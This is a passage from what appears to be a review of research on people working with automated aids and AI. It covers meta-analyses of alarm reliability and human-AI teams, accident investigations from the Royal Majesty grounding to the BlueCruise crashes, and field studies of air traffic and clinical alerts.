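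Reliability is also a misleading measure when faults are rare. If only 2% of intervals contain a fault, an alarm that never sounds is 98% reliable. Rein and colleagues encountered this problem with a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. When they counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, the program was right up to 96% of the time, but controllers wouldn't have worried about many of those pairs. When the researchers gave the program no credit for correctly staying silent, the figure fell to 19% at best. The same program could therefore be far above or far below the threshold, depending on how reliability is calculated.

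For these reasons, designers shouldn't treat 70% as a general rule. Most participants were also new to the task, and an aid that helps a beginner may hinder an expert who already does well without it. Designers would do better to compare how people perform the real task with and without the aid.

Schuler and Yang pooled evidence on how often people follow an aid without checking it. An extended version of their analysis covers 22 studies in which people also had another task. When the share of correct alarms was 10 percentage points higher, people acted on about 7% more of the alarms without checking. When the share of correct silences was 10 percentage points higher, they accepted about 9% more of the silences. The difference between these two effects was not significant. People therefore adjust to an aid's record, but the analysis measured their behaviour rather than their trust or performance.

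### More automation and harder failures

The meta-analysis of reliability compared having an aid with having none. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, to examine what happens as a machine takes over more of the task. A system counted as more automated if the machine did more of the work at one stage, or if it also handled later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

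Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the arrangements in each experiment once by degree of automation and once by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the two orders were the same, −1 means they were opposite, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
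| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked, but worsened it when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The evidence that more automation reduced workload is weaker. The effect fell just short of statistical significance, and in two of the 12 experiments people reported more workload with more automation.

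The trade-off was steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the score for performance after a failure was −0.90, although only two seem to have measured it. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They advise designers who are seriously worried about people having to take over from the machine to leave them some part in decisions.

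Whether more automation is worth having depends on how often it fails. If it saves one minute per task when it works and adds 30 minutes when it fails, it saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than one task in 31. The meta-analysis can't provide the numbers for this calculation because rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size.

Most of the experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not respond significantly worse, and they scored better on a measure of awareness. Jamieson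 and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who developed the model, disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the automation was still working when the valve failed. The model concerns what happens when the computer support breaks down or gives bad advice, and working support may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew their current values. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

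The objection about the valve shows that the study didn't properly test the trade-off. But it doesn't establish that the trade-off exists in control rooms, since only three of the 18 pooled experiments used experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex real workplaces.

### Pairs compared with the better of person and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known recent meta-analysis in the field, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

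On average, human-AI combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). People often misreport the first result as showing that AI makes people perform worse, or that the pair does worse than both of its members. The paper's discussion may have encouraged this by describing the groups as doing worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone".

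Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people did two classification tasks with equally accurate AIs.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points to 69%, but the pair was still four points less accurate than the AI alone. People would have done equally well by following the AI in a random 78% of cases and using their own judgement in the rest. With the birds, the pair was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Random switching can't achieve that, so people must have been fairly good at telling when to follow the AI.

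The pooled results follow the same pattern. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the arrangements, so someone who couldn't judge this would often replace a right answer with a wrong one. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, such losses could become more common unless the arrangements change.

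The type of task also mattered. The combination did worse than the better of the human or AI alone when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The difference between these results is significant, but the gain for creating is not significantly different from zero, and only 34 of the 370 effects came from such tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think creating may suit a combination because the person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts.

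Almost all the variation between the effects reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular human-AI pair. The average loss may also be limited to older studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. The loss may be slightly overstated too, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score got it partly by luck, which makes the standard the pair has to beat slightly too high.

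These results only indirectly support the claim that poorly fitted interaction affects performance. When a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, it suggests that they worked together badly, but most of the experiments didn't compare a good arrangement with a poor one. In only three experiments, researchers assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to be informative.

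### Newer AI and the chance to learn

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore had AI agents search for experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

The averages were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). But only 171 effects, from 54 experiments, allowed the second comparison, and the average difference shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments. Gains over people alone also tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. The agents may have made mistakes. An AI from another company rechecked the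 figures from 30 papers and found no errors, but that is a small sample.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This fits the suggestion from 2024, which now has more evidence, but the finding is still a correlation, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. That could be because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is better at the task than they are.

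Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a different reason for the disappointing results of the 2024 meta-analysis. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants received such feedback in only ten of the papers.

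Explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with better performance (*g* = 0.30), although the confidence interval includes zero. Feedback plausibly explains the difference, because people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to believe. However, none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Jones and colleagues did assign it at random, and found that it helped students tell a good adviser from a bad one.

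If Berger and colleagues are right, the 2024 average partly measures how well people perform with an AI they have just started using. People at work might learn to do better, but only if they find out when the AI was wrong.

### What drives trust

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), Peter Hancock and colleagues found that trust in a robot was most strongly related to how well the robot performed. They found little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. Schaefer and colleagues extended this work to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), using 164 comparisons between conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

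Calibrated trust would produce a link between performance and trust, because people would trust better machines more. Such a link also agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. But the link can be strong even if everyone trusts machines too much, as long as they trust better ones more.

Such a link also cannot establish that poor fit causes distrust. A false alarm is both a sign of a badly set threshold and a mistake by the machine, so trust may fall because of the mistake rather than the poor fit. To separate the two, researchers would have to pool experiments that measured trust while changing the alarm threshold, the division of control, the timing or the display, but not the machine's capability. Natarajan and colleagues kept the robot's rule constant in their first frozen-lake experiment, but they did not measure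 trust in that experiment.

### Gaps in the pooled evidence

The pooled evidence is strongest on the division of work between people and machines, mainly its effect on performance, and there is some on control that shifts during a task. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled experiments on adaptive automation, which reassigns functions between people and machines as they work, and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. If most of the systems in such an average hand over control smoothly, the average can hide the harm done by systems that hand it over badly.

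Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This finding about timing concerns the order of work in a clinic, so it is little help in deciding when an alarm should sound or an assistant should interrupt.

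There is less pooled evidence on alarm thresholds than the number of experiments would lead one to expect. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of alarms that were correct and how much an aid helped. The meta-analyses of displays cover explanations and confidence scores, but not dashboards or the long records that people check when they supervise an agent.

Nobody seems to have pooled experiments on conflict for control. There are few of them, and researchers don't yet measure conflict in a standard way. Chiou and colleagues inferred conflicts from the number of switches and from what operators said. Ramesh and colleagues counted them directly, but the experimenter recorded more conflicts than the operators reported. Before pooling results, researchers would have to agree on what counts as a conflict, and then compare systems that differ in little else.

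## Accident investigations

Accident investigators, unlike most experimenters, study people who had often used a machine for months or years before it failed, with lives at stake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated three of the cases below. For each accident, it names a probable cause, which may have several parts, and lists contributing factors. It can recommend changes but can't require them.

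### The cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. There were no injuries, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs how this happened:

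1. About an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose.
2. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and doesn't correct for wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat.
3. The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, which had not programmed it to check for that mark. It went on steering by the estimated positions, and the map on the main console looked the same as before.
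4. Wind and sea pushed the ship west by about half a nautical mile an hour. The officers plotted its position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the same receiver.
5. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye.
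6. Lookouts reported high red lights, which ships in those lanes can't normally see, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer took no action. He had not seen the next buoy either, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track.
7. At 10:25 p.m. the ship hit the shoal.

The ship had a loud alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. Once the cable came loose, both positions were calculated from the same speed and compass readings. They drifted from the ship's true position together, so the alarm stayed silent for about 33 hours.

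Earlier GPS faults had usually set off this alarm and made the map jump, so the officers had learned to rely on the alarm's silence as a sign that all was well. They probably didn't know that one kind of failure would disable the check. They also had reason to place high trust in the GPS, which had worked well for about three years. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked temporal specificity, because it reflected the long record and not the state of the receiver that day. A one-second chirp in another part of the bridge did little to correct that trust.

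The NTSB divided the probable cause among the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The officers had other ways to find the error. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the right position at the grounding site. The depth alarm had also been left at zero, its setting for harbours, and might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding at the usual setting of three metres.

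Many of the Board's recommendations concerned equipment. It wanted critical alarms to sound until someone silences them, and autopilots to compare positions from independent receivers. The autopilot manufacturer had already warned in its manual that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that works faultlessly.

### Patriot missile batteries, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News. They also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot system wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar.

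The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the system's performance. Its full report is classified, but MIT Technology Review quotes the public summary. The batteries ran largely automatically, and "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". The panel noted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, presumably because a crew would not have time to consider each target.

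Iraq fired few missiles, however, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. Similarly, when a fault is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

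A British inquiry into the loss of the Royal Air Force Tornado found that the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars while it was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply identifying it as friendly, probably because its transponder had failed. The crew of the battery believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic.

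The American panel reached similar conclusions about the system as a whole. It found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and that batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the panel also thought that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. A greater role would probably have helped only if the operators had also had better information, because a person with a minute to decide and no independent view of the target can do little except approve what the software proposes.

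Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel called this old weakness "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The operators trusted the software too much, as the army had trained them to do.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The timeline below draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with details from the news site Rappler and from *Blind Spot*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

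| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her classification, it restarted its tracking and so failed to predict her path. |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The software now identified a moving bicycle and an imminent collision. It dropped the plan and suppressed hard braking. |
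| About 1 | The operator looked up at the road. |
| 0.2 | The system alerted the operator that it was slowing down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer left, at 39 mph. |

A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so it was more than 100 metres away at the first detection. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from that speed in about 60 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

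Uber's engineers had restricted hard braking because the software could react to hazards that weren't there. When the system calculated that braking could no longer prevent a crash, it left emergency action to the operator. By a rough calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have halved the car's speed when it hit the pedestrian. Uber also kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off while its own system was driving. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

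The operator was therefore the only remaining protection, but the system didn't warn her until it was too late to act. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reports. A second operator might have noticed that she was looking down.

The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. In its final report, the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It named her failure to watch the road and the automation as the probable cause, and called such distraction a typical effect of complacency. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to counter complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

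Uber later told the Board that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better engineering could have prevented the crash even with an inattentive operator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

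On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The trouble began when a Florida workshop miscalibrated a replacement sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Lion Air's mechanics installed the sensor without catching the error. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had similar problems but landed safely. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, that crew left an incomplete record of the defect, and nobody repaired it.

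On the last flight, the sensor wrongly indicated a steep nose-up angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch on the control column to bring it up again. A few seconds later MCAS pushed it back down, and this happened more than 20 times. The pilots also had several other warnings to deal with, because the same faulty sensor affected their speed and altitude readings. They lost control soon after the captain handed over to the first officer.

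The pilots couldn't have trusted MCAS too much or too little, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training. They were in a conflict for control, like the operators with Chiou's robot controller, but didn't know what was counteracting their inputs. Boeing had assumed that a crew would quickly recognise the symptoms and switch off the electric motor that moves the tail. The crew of the previous flight did eventually switch the motor off, but they had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help.

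KNKT listed nine contributing factors without singling out any one as the cause. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information, the maintenance errors and the crew's performance. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises the report as treating Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required the other factors.

The second crash is harder to attribute to secrecy alone. After the first, Boeing told airlines about the problem and reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the pilots did switch the motor off. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

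Investigators disagreed about how much of this was due to the crew. In their final report in 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that the report included too little about how the pilots had managed the plane's speed and tail. Before the MAX could return to service, the US aviation regulator required Boeing to make MCAS compare readings from both sensors and to stop it from pushing the nose down repeatedly.

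### Partly automated driving, 2024–2026

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on mapped highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road, and a camera monitors where they look.

In February 2024, a Ford on BlueCruise was travelling at 75 mph at night in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked. The driver was probably following directions to a charging station, and the camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

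| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The system classified him as attentive. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat, watching the road only 4% of the time without ever getting a warning.

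Above 65 mph, the cruise control also did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this restriction because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual didn't mention the restriction, and BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Automatic emergency braking was on, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect the current technology to respond reliably in such conditions. The driver therefore had to respond to stopped cars himself, but the attention monitor let him look away.

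A week later, in Philadelphia, a Ford on BlueCruise hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed both their drivers. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a stand-in driver in the same position and found that the car's driver-monitoring system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windshield.

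The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and attributed their distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the system's inability to detect the stopped car contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit it contributed to the one in Philadelphia. The San Antonio crash is better evidence about the system's design, because the Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and looking at a phone, and could easily have crashed without BlueCruise.

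When the Board published its findings in March 2026, the United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the Board had asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to develop one. It now asked NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road and distinguish between looking at a phone and looking at the road. NHTSA had, however, acted through a recall in December 2023, when Tesla agreed to add warnings to about two million cars after the agency found that Autopilot's safeguards might not prevent misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough.

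The European Union has gone further, requiring systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. To earn Euro NCAP's top ratings, cars must also detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so a monitor like that would probably have caught the pattern. It's less clear that another warning would have saved anyone, because he received a warning eight seconds before the crash and was looking at the screen again within about three seconds.

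### Missing successes and hindsight

These investigations are good evidence of how such failures happen. The Royal Majesty's crew went a day and a half without noticing that the ship's GPS was disconnected, a situation no researcher would create as an experiment, and the ship's records allowed investigators to trace the failure almost minute by minute. The investigations also confirm that experienced professionals, not just students in laboratories, can miss a failure when the machine gives little warning of it.

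Accident investigations can't show how often a design fails, because investigators rarely examine trips on which nothing happened. Crash counts can't show this either, partly because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways. Manufacturers have to report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, and between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla accounted for 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford submitted 35. But Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum. To compare the two systems, researchers would also need to know how far people drive with each. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that manufacturers report this mileage, but NHTSA never required it.

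Investigations also over-represent misuse, because it is easier to see that someone relied on a machine that failed than to notice that a machine people had switched off would have helped. The cases in this section are therefore weak evidence about whether misuse or disuse does more harm overall. One exception, where the investigation did identify disuse, is the 1997 Korean Air crash in Guam, which killed 228 people. The aviation authority had restricted a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low, because it gave too many nuisance alarms, and the NTSB listed the restriction as a contributing factor.

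Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what led to it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who were told how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. The second officer of the Royal Majesty met the warning signs one at a time over about two hours, among routine reports, with a detailed map that showed the ship on course. The same signs look obvious when they are listed together and the reader knows that the ship ran aground.

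Investigators can guard against hindsight by asking what a competent person would have done with the information available at the time. The NTSB applied this test to a cruise ship's second officer who had ignored radio calls from fishing boats that saw the ship in the wrong place. It judged that ignoring the calls was reasonable, because they gave a position 17 miles from where he believed he was and didn't sound urgent. But the same test doesn't excuse him for telling the master he had seen a buoy when he hadn't.

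### Whether "overtrust" shifts the blame

Some critics object that words such as "overreliance" and "complacency" present a design problem as the operator's fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but brought no criminal charges against Uber.

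The objection has force because investigators often infer the attitude from the accident. They know that an officer didn't check the Loran-C or that a driver looked at a screen, which is evidence of reliance but doesn't show that trust was the reason. The Philadelphia driver might have used her phone in any car, and the San Antonio driver may just have been lost. Explaining a missed fault by complacency is circular if missing the fault is itself the proof of complacency.

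How far investigators trace the causes of a crash also affects who appears responsible. In its testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe crash, the NTSB directly linked the large majority of road deaths to human error. Investigators who look no further than the operator's phone use will count the Tempe death among them. If they also ask why a single person had to watch a road for hours, with the car's own emergency braking switched off, they will find decisions by managers and engineers that Parasuraman and Riley would call abuse of automation.

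The NTSB states that it doesn't assign fault or blame, and its recommendations are mostly consistent with this. After the BlueCruise crashes it issued six new recommendations, three to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the US Department of Transportation, and none was for drivers to pay more attention. The Board used its finding of overreliance as a reason to change the system, arguing that warnings to drivers have had limited effect. However, news reports and lawyers are most likely to repeat the probable cause, and in all three car crashes the NTSB's statement of it began with the driver.

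## Studies of systems in everyday use

Studies of everyday use can include days when nothing goes wrong, unlike accident investigations. Radar recordings, prescribing software and AI agents provide records of thousands of instances of what people do.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Air traffic control computers raise a conflict alert when they predict that two aircraft are about to pass closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts from five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not answer true alerts more slowly or less often, and they did not let more aircraft get too close. In Dixon's joystick experiment, by contrast, a similar proportion of alarms were false (44%), and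 the false alarms made students much slower to respond.

A larger study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), also found that controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. It used computer data and voice recordings to trace how controllers responded to 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low. The alerts came from five en-route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports.

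| | En-route centres | Terminal facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts with no response | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warnings with no response | 91% | 61% |
| Conflict alerts too brief to have needed a response | 31% | 36% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances. A nuisance alert can be correct by the program's rules but give the controller no new information, which probably explains why this figure is so much higher than 47%. The two studies may not be independent, because Wickens commented on the FAA analysis and both covered five en-route facilities.

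The best explanation for the difference from the laboratory is that controllers have their own information. They watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so checking an alert takes little effort, whereas Dixon's students had to leave another task to read an awkward gauge. Results from the mining game suggest that easy checking may be enough even without expertise. Experience may help controllers judge which alerts are plausible, but neither study compared experienced controllers with new ones.

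These results don't rule out occasional lapses. About 263 of Wickens's alerts were true. If controllers had already acted in two-thirds of those cases, only about 90 alerts tested how they respond to a danger they haven't noticed, and the study could easily have missed a failure that happens once in a hundred cases. The FAA had commissioned its research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers and reduce their trust, but didn't measure trust. They recommended alerts that become more obvious as the danger grows, and a function that silences an alert temporarily and reactivates it if the situation gets worse.

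In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied a much worse alarm. In 11 months, a control system in West Africa raised 315 short-term conflict alerts, and 313 were false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft. The system had failed to merge the aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft was broadcasting, and treated the two as separate aircraft about to collide.

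Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and 27% said they suppressed them. If each analysis takes 30 seconds, checking all 315 alerts would take less than three hours over the 11 months, which is little time for catching two real conflicts. But the alerts tended to come when traffic was heavy and those seconds mattered more, and 73% of the controllers said that false alerts increased their workload. There were no incidents, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate warnings, but two genuine alerts are too few to show that suppressing the alerts was safe.

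### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns clinicians when two of a patient's drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found in a meta-analysis that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. People often cite such figures as evidence of alert fatigue, in which someone who gets too many alerts stops paying attention to them.

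Clinicians who override an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, analysed 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where physicians overrode 92%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, they followed the advice in most of the cases that the software counted as overrides. But they may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and the records don't show which of these happened.

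A blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease produced a similar pattern. Users overrode it 59.6% of the time, according to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. But in nearly nine out of ten overrides, they said they would remeasure the blood pressure, review the chart or talk to the patient, which are sensible steps before changing a prescription.

Even when clinicians do reject the advice, the override rate doesn't show how often they were wrong to do so. Suppose clinicians at two hospitals each override 80 of 100 alerts. At the first, 80 alerts are irrelevant and the clinicians override exactly those. At the second, only 30 are irrelevant, so at least 50 of the overrides are errors. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened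 to patients.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked at 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They also explain why fatigue is hard to infer from a high override rate. A clinician who has stopped reading alerts should override every type at about the same rate, but in one earlier study they discuss, the rates varied a lot between types. Drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides, though not the most overrides in total. The clinicians may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, the hospital should make the severity of an interaction clearer, and cutting the number of alerts might only remove some that matter.

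Research on alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reveals more about why clinicians dismiss the alerts than about how often they do. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts when staff were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, when the patient was under another team's care, when the alert interrupted urgent work, or when it conflicted with their own assessment. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely gave them new information.

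*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that sepsis alerts at one children's intensive care unit went off more than twice as often as staff wanted, and often after staff had already recognised the sepsis. Routine breathing treatments triggered about 15% of the alerts. A clinician who closes such an alert does not necessarily distrust the system, just as an air traffic controller may dismiss an alert about an aircraft they have already turned without distrusting theirs. But overriding an alert because it conflicts with one's own assessment could be either good judgement or disuse, depending on whether the patient turns out to have sepsis.

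### A system that acts at the last moment

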